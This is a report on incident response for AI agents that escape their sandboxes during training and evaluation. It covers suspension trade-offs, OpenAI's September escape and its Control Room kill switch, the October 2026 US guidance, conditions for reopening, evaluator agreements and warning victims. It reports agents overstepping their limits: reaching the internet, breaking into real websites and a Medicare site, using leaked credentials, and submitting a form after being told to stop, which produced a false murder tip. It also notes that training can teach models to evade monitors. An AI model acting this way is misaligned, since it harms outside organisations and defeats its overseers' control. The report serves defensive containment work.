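The direct cost is idle machines and delayed work, and the operator can compare it with the cost of waiting. Suppose that freezing a run for 30 minutes costs $1,000, and that a real escape does $200,000 of damage on average if it continues for those 30 minutes. If $p$ is the chance that an alert is real, freezing at once is cheaper when

$$p \times 200{,}000 > 1{,}000,$$

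which is when more than one alert in 200 is real. If one in 50 is real, waiting costs an average of $4,000 per alert, four times as much as freezing.

This calculation leaves out some important harms. Staff who see 49 false alarms for every real one may start to clear alarms without checking them. An agent that keeps a hospital's computers running may do more harm by stopping than by finishing its task. A suspension can also interrupt safety research. In August, OpenAI wrote that a significant number of workloads involving its Astra model were still on hold until it could move them to more secure environments.

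Saul (2026), who heads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises operators to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. The hospital might decide to cut off the agent's internet access at once but leave the agent connected to the hospital's machines until a technician takes over.

Good records also let operators suspend fewer channels. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that operators who don't know how far an incident extends may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. If one agent misuses a forgotten allowlist entry, an operator who knows which 12 sandboxes have that entry can close those 12 channels instead of having to close them all.

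### The incident of 20 September

When one of OpenAI's agents got online on 20 September 2026, the company already had a rule for suspending activity. Under the rule, published on 18 August, a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are "expected to pause the activity". The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring required for the rule adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

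The time an escaped agent has outside the boundary is the sum of three delays:

$$T = t_{\text{alert}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}}.$$

The automatic stop failed in September, and staff had to end the run by hand. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* gives no cause for the failure. The table compares what happened with the August rule.

| Minutes after the agent got online | Event |
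|---|---|
| 15 at most | Monitoring raises the alert |
| About 18 | A reviewer acknowledges it |
| About 45 | Latest stop under the August rule |
| About 150 | Staff stop the run by hand |

If the alert had the highest priority, the rule called for a stop well over an hour and a half earlier than it happened. At a steady rate, an agent can send less than a third as much data in 45 minutes as in 150 minutes. This agent did very little with its time. It sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. But an agent with a worse purpose would have had the same amount of time.

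A 30-minute limit makes sense for an alert that staff can't interpret. Staff should recognise much faster that an agent in an offline environment is sending questions to a public chatbot. The August rule also allowed up to an hour, because OpenAI aimed to issue each alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something, and staff then had another 30 minutes to clear it.

The rule also depended on people. A reviewer who expects a run to stop by itself may acknowledge the alert and move on to the investigation. There is no evidence that this happened in September, but a designer should allow for it. The system that stops a run should confirm that the run has stopped and, if it can't do so within a minute, page somebody who can cut off the network.

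A better rule would close the outside channel as soon as a serious alert appears and use the 30 minutes to decide what to do with the run. Closing the channel at 15 minutes would have cut the possible leak to a third of what could get out by minute 45, and a false alarm would have interrupted outside access for half an hour. This assumes the gateway can close the route the agent is using. When an agent has found a route that nobody knew about, staff have to stop the agent or disconnect the whole cluster.

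### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a new way of stopping agents. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job gets an identity number from a central service. When the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue. To stop a job, a person or a monitor tells Control Room to withdraw the job's authorisation. Within 35 seconds, the engine starts refusing all further requests from that job.

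The delay comes from a cache, which means the engine doesn't have to query Control Room for every one of a very large number of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the engines reject every request, so the system fails closed, but research stops across the company.

The stop no longer relies on each job's own code. OpenAI's research jobs are numerous and change often, so a shutdown routine inside them could easily break, while the inference engines share a small amount of uniform code. Jobs that run agents must also have an approved safety case. An operator who copied the design could set it to automatically stop every job that depends on a safety case when that case is voided.

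Control Room shortens only $t_{\text{stop}}$. If the September reviewer had ordered a stop on acknowledging the alert, the model would have stopped producing output after about 19 minutes. If the reviewer had taken two hours to decide, the 35 seconds would hardly have mattered. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the job's process may keep running after it loses access to the model. A program the agent had already written could therefore keep sending data, so the operator still has to close the channel at the gateway. OpenAI hasn't published independent test results or the number of jobs it has stopped because of false alarms.

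### The US guidance of October 2026

On 16 October, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The agencies use "super intelligence" (SI) for what most people call advanced AI. They define an SI control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set to define the task or keep it under human oversight. The limits can be implicit, and the incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

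The NanoGPT upload was a control incident under this definition, although it hurt nobody. An agent nearly using a forgotten allowlist entry would be a near-miss. Anthropic's July breaches are harder to classify because the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. The definition excludes cases where an agent obeys instructions planted by an outsider, because the agencies count those actions as instructed.

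TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises that exclusion. It also objects that the agencies' list of layers to monitor includes the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network, but omits the logins and tokens an agent uses to act on other people's systems. Mitiga has a commercial interest in security, but both points matter for suspension. A hijacked agent can do as much damage as one that acts on its own, so an operator should close the channel after any unauthorised crossing and investigate the cause afterwards.

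Practices 1 and 2 cover preparation. Much of Practice 1 appears in earlier sections, including narrow permissions, allowlists and single-use infrastructure. The important parts for suspension are a written policy that matches responses to defined scenarios, a system that enforces the policy automatically, and a fast way to block or end an agent's activity. Practice 2 adds severity scores, drills and outside auditors. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, Practice 2 also calls for training runs, evaluations and deployments to start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk.

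Under practices 3 and 4, operators define each agent's boundary, monitor every layer and place decoys to catch agents that have crossed the boundary. They also test their monitors by attacking them, and treat the text a monitor reads as a possible attack on it.

Practice 5 concerns evidence. National Law Review lists what to preserve, including the model's weights, saved copies from training, the environment, the logs and refused actions. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, because a model from the same family might share the blind spot that allowed the incident. Human checks would also help correct a current habit. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models in tests (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent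 testing for frontier AI systems*).

Under practice 6, operators automatically stop the runs involved, pause similar agents, cancel any credentials the agents reached and rebuild whatever they compromised. The agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering as well as misbehaviour, which supports the rule that the channel closes when the monitor stops reporting.

Practice 7 is about recovery, and it contains most of what an operator needs to know before restarting:

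- rebuild from copies of the weights, code and settings that staff have verified
- patch or report every flaw the agent exploited
- check that the monitors, logs, allowlists, permission limits and stops all work
- show that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it
- write down the decision to restart and the risk that remains

Staff need to verify the copies before restoring them, because an agent may have altered something days before anyone noticed. Last night's copy may contain the agent's changes.

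For incidents during training, the agencies also require "training-safe recovery", which must neither reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident nor make it harder to detect next time. Suppose a model escapes, gets the answer to its task from an outside chatbot and earns a reward for it. Continuing training from that point may teach the model that escaping works. Penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to avoid the monitor. Restoring a copy saved before the incident undoes the effect of the reward, but the model may make the same discovery again if the task and environment stay the same. OpenAI took the most cautious course in September and said it would not resume training the model involved.

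The guidance gives operators a good list of checks but leaves a standard way of scoring an incident's severity to future work, so two companies could respond quite differently to the same event. Under the guidance, the company's own leaders decide whether to resume. The practices are voluntary, although National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably.

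### A model set of reopening conditions

An operator can turn these practices into six conditions for reopening a channel:

1. Staff have found the cause, can reproduce the failure in an isolated copy, and know why earlier checks missed it.
2. The repair stops the failure in that copy, along with variations that a capable attacker has tried.
3. Staff have looked for the same weakness in every similar path and closed the ones they found.
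4. Drills on the real system show that an alarm leads to a completed stop, even when a monitor has failed.
5. Somebody who gains nothing from reopening has seen the evidence and had the power to refuse.
6. The channel first carries a small amount of closely watched traffic.

An incident can have more than one cause. In September, there was both a route out and a stop that didn't work. If OpenAI had repaired only the route, an agent that found another route could again have stayed online for hours.

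Sometimes staff can't find the cause of a failure because the log is incomplete or they can't reproduce what happened. They can still reopen the channel if they redesign it so that none of the plausible causes would let an agent through. Otherwise it should stay closed, however long the investigation has taken.

OpenAI's failed repair of its package service in July shows why the third condition is needed. After the Hugging Face breach, the company strengthened its environment much more thoroughly, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that those upgrades were also insufficient. After the September escape, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, wondered whether the company would "slap a Band-Aid on this" or find the root cause.

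Drills have to use the real system, because a stop that works in a small test may fail when a thousand agents are running. MeriTalk reports that Matthew Rogers, who works on industrial control systems at CISA, told operators of essential services that "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work". The 59 alarm tests in the coding agent's safety case would meet this condition if staff ran them on the real system and included some in which a monitor had failed.

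The sixth condition needs numbers, because an operator can expand access too quickly after a good start. The 95% upper bound used earlier is about $3/n$ after $n$ clean runs. If the operator then allows $k$ times as many runs in the next stage, the number of breaches to expect at that bound is

$$kn \times \frac{3}{n} = 3k.$$

After 300 clean runs, the breach rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 3 breaches in the next 300 runs or 30 in the next 3,000. An operator who wants to expand use of the channel faster needs other evidence, such as a stronger model's failed attempt to breach it.

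The restricted period must also last longer than the operator takes to discover a problem. According to TechRadar, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the incident went undetected for 72 days. An operator who ended a 30-day trial in mid-August would have recorded that run as problem-free.

### Two suspensions of live internet access

On 9 October, Anthropic announced that it had restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations and had discontinued some public evaluations or moved them offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It had found models breaking rules on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting it. Anthropic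 said these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents it had disclosed earlier. The restrictions last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

OpenAI had already banned live internet access in frontier training when it announced the ban on 23 October. According to the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, the September model escaped from the offline replica, so OpenAI had removed live access before 20 September. OpenAI separately paused training, for 11 days according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and resumed it on 1 October, still without live internet access.

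OpenAI gave three reasons for keeping the channel closed: the current state of alignment research, its own monitoring, and security on the internet. The policy will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget notes that the company didn't explain what those safeguards would be. On 18 November OpenAI repeated that it was training frontier models without live internet access.

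Anthropic's announcement covered closing access in evaluations, while OpenAI's covered training. OpenAI said that "most evaluation" doesn't need the internet, which allows for exceptions. According to IT之家, OpenAI also gives models wider access, including to more of the internet, once employees start using them for practical work. A model needs a safety review to reach that stage. That review may in effect be the decision to reopen access for a particular model, even while the ban on live access in training stays in place.

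The table compares the six conditions with what The Tribune reports about Anthropic and what OpenAI has announced:

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cause found | In part; it is still reviewing transcripts and is fixing training tasks that reward working around restrictions | It identified the wrong setting behind the September escape |
| Repair tested | New blocking tools stopped every reported case | Its own agents attacked the environment, and it fixed what they found |
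| Similar paths checked | Under way for evaluations, internal use and training | Extensive, and continuing |
| Stop mechanism proven | No drills reported | Control Room, with a stated limit of 35 seconds but no independent results |
| Independent approval | None reported | Possible review by an internal group, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board |
| Limited first use | None reported | Staged use of models, but no announced plan for live access in training |

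OpenAI has the stronger evidence, mainly because its red-teaming looked for unknown paths. Anthropic tested its blocking tools on the cases that had prompted it to improve them. That check is necessary, but it reveals little about the next case, which will probably look different.

Neither company meets the condition of independent approval. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring, but their review doesn't meet the condition because it covered the monitoring as it was before the autumn's repairs.

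The stated conditions for reopening live access are weaker than the work behind them. Anthropic's is easier to turn into a test, since an outsider could ask how often its monitoring misses a violation, but Anthropic doesn't specify how low that rate must be to count as "reliable". OpenAI's condition depends partly on the security of other people's websites, which OpenAI can't fix alone. A company could claim to have met either condition at almost any time, and competition will make that tempting.

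A developer can name the kind of evidence it will require before reopening a channel without fixing every figure, and can promise to raise the figures when models improve. Some vagueness is defensible because a threshold that suits today's models may be far too low for the next one, and a company that has promised to reopen at a certain number may feel bound to do it. For an evaluation that needs the live web, the developer could announce that it will reopen access for 100 runs on ten named websites whose owners have agreed, after 59 successful stop drills and a review by outsiders who can refuse permission. It could also commit to closing access again at the first request to any other site.

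## Dealing with evaluators and affected organisations

Developers often have outside organisations test their models, and containment then depends on the staff of both organisations. Typically the evaluator runs the sandbox, while the model stays on the developer's servers. A program called a harness carries the model's commands to the sandbox and returns the results, so it needs a network connection even when the sandbox must have none. Two engineers can therefore disagree about whether a test is online and both be right, because one is referring to the harness and the other to the sandbox.

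Each organisation may then rely on a check that it thinks the other has made. Suppose a careful check finds an open connection 90% of the time. An organisation that checks before every run misses 10% of open connections. Now suppose two organisations share the job, and each checks before only half of the runs, independently, because it trusts the other. Each finds 45% of open connections, so the share that both miss is

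$$0.55 \times 0.55 \approx 0.30.$$

Sharing the job this way lets through three times as many open connections as giving it to one organisation that always does it.

### The evaluations of summer 2026

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, ran exercises in which a model had to find hidden information in a simulated environment. It told the models that they had no internet access, but a wrong setting gave them access. In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real website. OpenAI reports that its model broke into that site, mistaking it for part of the simulation, and used credentials it found to operate the site. When OpenAI published this account on 4 August, Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

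The assumptions that the environment was offline and that the target's name belonged to nobody were both wrong. If either had been right, the model would not have reached the site. The statement that the models were offline also removed a safeguard, because a model that believes everything it encounters is simulated has no reason to avoid harming a real company.

Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and paused the evaluations. It also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment. Anthropic found three breaches in about 141,000 test runs. These follow the same pattern, and TechRadar attributes them to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. Meta also blamed a misconfigured test, and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

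In TechRadar, a co-founder of Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that these four developers disclosed between July and October. The co-founder's own tally is over 80 incidents, about half of which reached an outside party. The victims include a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed a malicious software package. These totals are one person's count, and they cover training as well as evaluations.

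The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download their own tools, as a human attacker would. Its instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. OpenAI says that AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. AISI thinks the lack of instructions on internet use may have contributed to these events.

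In one of those two events, GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that the other developer's agent had left in public view. A developer's containment can therefore depend on how well an evaluator removes what a competitor's model leaves behind. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, so for six days OpenAI couldn't check whether its model was doing the same thing elsewhere.

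### An agreement between developer and evaluator

In August OpenAI said it would review how it agrees scope, isolation, credential handling, monitoring and stop conditions with its evaluators. Irregular is preparing a white paper on running such tests safely. The cases so far support an agreement along these lines:

| Question | Term | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the boundary? | Whoever controls the sandbox's network, through one named person | Each side relying on the other |
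| Who tests it before each run? | The owner, from inside the sandbox, with a result that the other side can verify | A wrong setting that lasts for months |
| Which names and addresses may appear in an exercise? | Only reserved ones, or ones that the evaluator owns | An attack on a stranger with the same name |
| What may the model do on an open connection? | Only what the instructions list and a gateway allows | Models guessing what the evaluator meant |
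| Who can stop a run? | Either side, at once and without the other's consent | Delay while two companies confer |
| Who keeps the records? | Each side keeps its own, for an agreed period | A gap that neither side can fill |
| Who hears about an incident? | The other side within hours, and every developer that uses the same environment | One developer continuing after another has stopped |

The developer can verify the boundary test without relying on the evaluator's word. The test script tries to contact a server that the developer controls, and if anything arrives, the developer's computers block the model from running. They also block it if the evaluator sends no record of the test, since nothing would arrive from a script that never ran. The evaluator still has to compare the actual settings with the intended ones, because the sandbox might block that server but allow others.

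Evaluators can safely use names ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. However, a model may recognise such a name as a sign that the exercise isn't real and behave differently. An evaluator who wants more realism can register an ordinary name and keep renewing it, because a stranger can buy it once the registration lapses. Private numerical addresses, such as those beginning with 10, don't work on the public internet, but they can match machines on the evaluator's own office network, so the sandbox has to block access to that network too.

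The developer can stop a run by no longer answering requests for the model's output, and the evaluator can stop it by shutting down its machines. But a developer could use this power to end a test that was going badly for it. The agreement should require whoever stops a run to give a written reason, and it should let the evaluator keep and publish its results up to that point.

The records are also divided between the developer, who has the model's output, and the evaluator, who has the network log. The output can show that the model tried to contact a website, and the log shows whether the request left the sandbox. An investigator needs both, with times from the same clock. A developer could train its next model on the test questions, so evaluators have a good reason not to hand everything over in advance. They can keep the transcripts and release the relevant parts after an incident.

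National Law Review advises companies to review the terms on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity in their contracts with model developers. Confidentiality needs the most care, because an ordinary clause forbidding an evaluator to discuss a client's unreleased model could delay a warning to a company whose systems the model has just broken into. The contract should make an exception for such warnings.

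### Organisations that never agreed to take part

An affected organisation has no such contract and may not notice the incident. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, looked like any other submission. Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for tips about an unsolved murder. It filled in the form as if it were a possible witness. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but the instructions did not rule out filling in forms.

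The website's email system treated the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. According to Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*, after Anthropic warned the police, they found the submission in the website's records and the email still in the spam folder. That made the warning easy to verify. The police reported no unauthorised access to their systems, so a search for signs of a break-in would have found nothing.

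Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme, had a harder job. In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past the restrictions on a Medicare statistics website and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the warning from documents that the government later gave to parliament:

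| Australian date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the website |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff see the email during a daily check |
| 14 September | They begin to test whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it |

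After the email, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, conceded that the agency could manage the inbox better. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* quotes her saying that the inbox was only "looked at once a day", and reports that it was prone to hoaxes.

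A genuine warning can look a lot like a hoax, since both come from a stranger who claims to know about a break-in. The recipient's staff can verify the sender by calling the developer on a number they looked up themselves, not through a link or number in the message. They can check whether the incident happened by comparing the details with their own records. OpenAI, for example, wrote in its email that its model had created a small test file on the server, which an administrator can look for. A match doesn't prove who sent the message, because an ordinary intruder would know the same facts. But staff can start repairs without knowing who sent it, and Services Australia was already strengthening its systems while it investigated.

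Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) advises on dealing with outside researchers who report a flaw, and much of its advice applies here. An organisation should keep the messages and relevant logs from the start, establish what access the sender had permission for, and find out whether the sender viewed or kept any data. It should also avoid threatening legal action by reflex, because that discourages honest reports. A developer whose agent has already broken in has done more than demonstrate a flaw, and the organisation may well have a claim against it, but the organisation needs the developer's evidence first.

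That evidence should include:

- the exact start and end times, with the time zone
- the network addresses and accounts the agent used
- every file the agent read, changed or copied
- anything it left behind, including programs, accounts and messages to other agents
- the relevant part of the transcript
- whether other runs reached the same organisation
- where the copied data is now, and who can see it

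The last item can cause a conflict. The US guidance tells developers to preserve the transcript that proves what an agent took, but that transcript may itself contain the stolen data. National Law Review recommends reconciling preservation with privacy and retention rules before an incident. One solution is to seal the original, limit access to investigators and delete every other copy, including any in training data.

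The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asks in a checklist whether an organisation's response plan covers a breach by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its customers. The checklist assumes that the organisation has a vendor to call. The Philadelphia police and Services Australia did not need to be customers of the developer to become involved, so an organisation should also publish a security contact address and have somebody read its messages several times a day.

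### What the reported delays measure

The figures that news reports often give for the two cases, 72 days for Philadelphia and 84 for Medicare, measure different intervals. The 72 days run from the false tip to Anthropic's discovery of it, while the 84 days run from the breach to OpenAI's email and so also include the time OpenAI took to send a warning. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) give the dates needed to compare them properly.

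| | Philadelphia | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 18 July | 18 June |
| Developer discovers it | 28 September | 11 August |
| Developer warns the organisation | 7 October | 10 September |
| Incident to discovery | 72 days | 54 days |
| Discovery to warning | 9 days | 30 days |
| Total | 81 days | 84 days |

OpenAI found its incident sooner but took more than three times as long to pass on the news, so the totals are almost the same. (The Medicare total uses a US date for the breach and an Australian date for the email. With Australian dates for both, it is 83 days.) Google's figure of roughly four months runs from the breach to the company's confirmation, so it can't be compared with either column without knowing when Google first suspected something.

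The two delays need different remedies. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. Better monitoring during the run would have shortened that delay. The 30-day delay that followed was procedural, and OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some validation is reasonable, since a developer that reports every suspicion will waste other people's time and teach them to ignore its messages. But a developer can state in its first notice which facts are still uncertain, and the recipient may be able to settle some of them from its own logs within hours.

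According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's system for publishing incidents puts those that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. It makes sense to delay publication until the owner of the affected system has repaired any flaw that others could exploit, but not to delay a private warning, because the owner can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about. The developer and the owner also need to coordinate the announcement. The Australian documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

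Delay can also destroy evidence. Let $d$ be the days to discovery, $n$ the days from discovery to the warning and $v$ the days the recipient needs to verify it. An organisation that wants its own records of the incident has to keep them for at least

$$R = d + n + v.$$

In the Medicare case this is $54 + 30 + 5 = 89$ days. TechRadar's critic of the US guidance gives 90 days as a typical retention period, which would have left an agency one day to save its logs. After a four-month delay, the logs would already have been deleted. Keeping logs for a year is cheap for a small website but can be expensive for a large one. The organisation can reduce the cost by keeping only records of who connected, when, and what they requested.

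### Practices 8 to 10 of the US guidance

Under Practice 8 of NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), as summarised by National Law Review, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including systems it only passed through to reach its final target. They should also share timelines and transcripts with incident responders, and lessons with the model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers involved. If developers follow this practice, an organisation in Services Australia's position would get most of the evidence listed above.

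Practice 9, on government, says developers should first meet their legal obligations, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and then volunteer information about control incidents and near-misses to NIST's and the NSA's AI centres. These reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, because a list of compromised machines wouldn't explain its behaviour. According to The Vanguard USA, Practice 10 asks developers to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

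The main objection, from the TechRadar article, is that the guidance neglects victims. The guidance states that it is for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, and that it may also apply to those that deploy them. None of the victims the article lists was training or evaluating an agent when it was hit. The guidance also tells developers to cancel credentials "under the organization's control", which leaves victims to find and cancel their own.

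This criticism is fair about what victims have to work out for themselves, such as how long to keep logs, but less fair in suggesting that the agencies forgot them. Practice 8 is about victims, and the guidance separately recommends that developers create a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents. A more serious weakness is that the practices are voluntary, and "as early as feasible" sets no deadline that a victim could hold a developer to.

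NIST may fill some of the gaps. It plans to update its general guidance on incident response, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in the workshop behind those plans asked for clear responsibilities across vendors and access to useful evidence, both of which were missing from the summer's evaluations.

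### Duties that bind

Binding law covers only some dealings with evaluators and affected organisations. The table lists the main general duties in the United States and the European Union, with their time limits as originally enacted. A company's lawyers should check for later amendments and industry-specific rules.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state laws on data breaches | An organisation holding certain personal data | The people affected, and often state officials | Varies by state |
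| US securities rules | A listed company that suffers a material cybersecurity incident | Investors | Four business days after deciding that it is material |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | The developer of a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | The organisation responsible for personal data | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours after becoming aware, for the authority |
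| EU NIS2 Directive | Operators in essential and important sectors | The national cyber security authority or response team | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 for a fuller report |
| EU AI Act | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay after a serious incident |

A 2022 US federal law also requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but only if CISA's implementing rule is in effect. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill that would set the same limit for the Pentagon's large AI suppliers was still a proposal in October 2026.

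Four of the six duties in the table fall mainly on the organisation that suffers the incident. It can't start to meet them until it knows what happened, so a developer that waits 30 days to send a warning delays every report that depends on that warning.

The two AI laws do bind developers, but their thresholds are high. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A serious incident under EU law must have consequences such as serious harm to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though it is debatable how far this exemption covers the most capable models.

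On the known facts, a case like Philadelphia's or Medicare's would probably not meet either threshold. Even if it did, the developer would have to report it to a public authority, but neither law specifically requires the developer to tell the organisation its agent had entered. That organisation would have to rely on general law, any contract with the developer, and the developer's goodwill.

A developer can close this gap by promising to warn a named security contact within 72 hours of discovering a breach, and to follow up with evidence as the investigation continues. Under that promise, Services Australia would have heard about the breach by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did.
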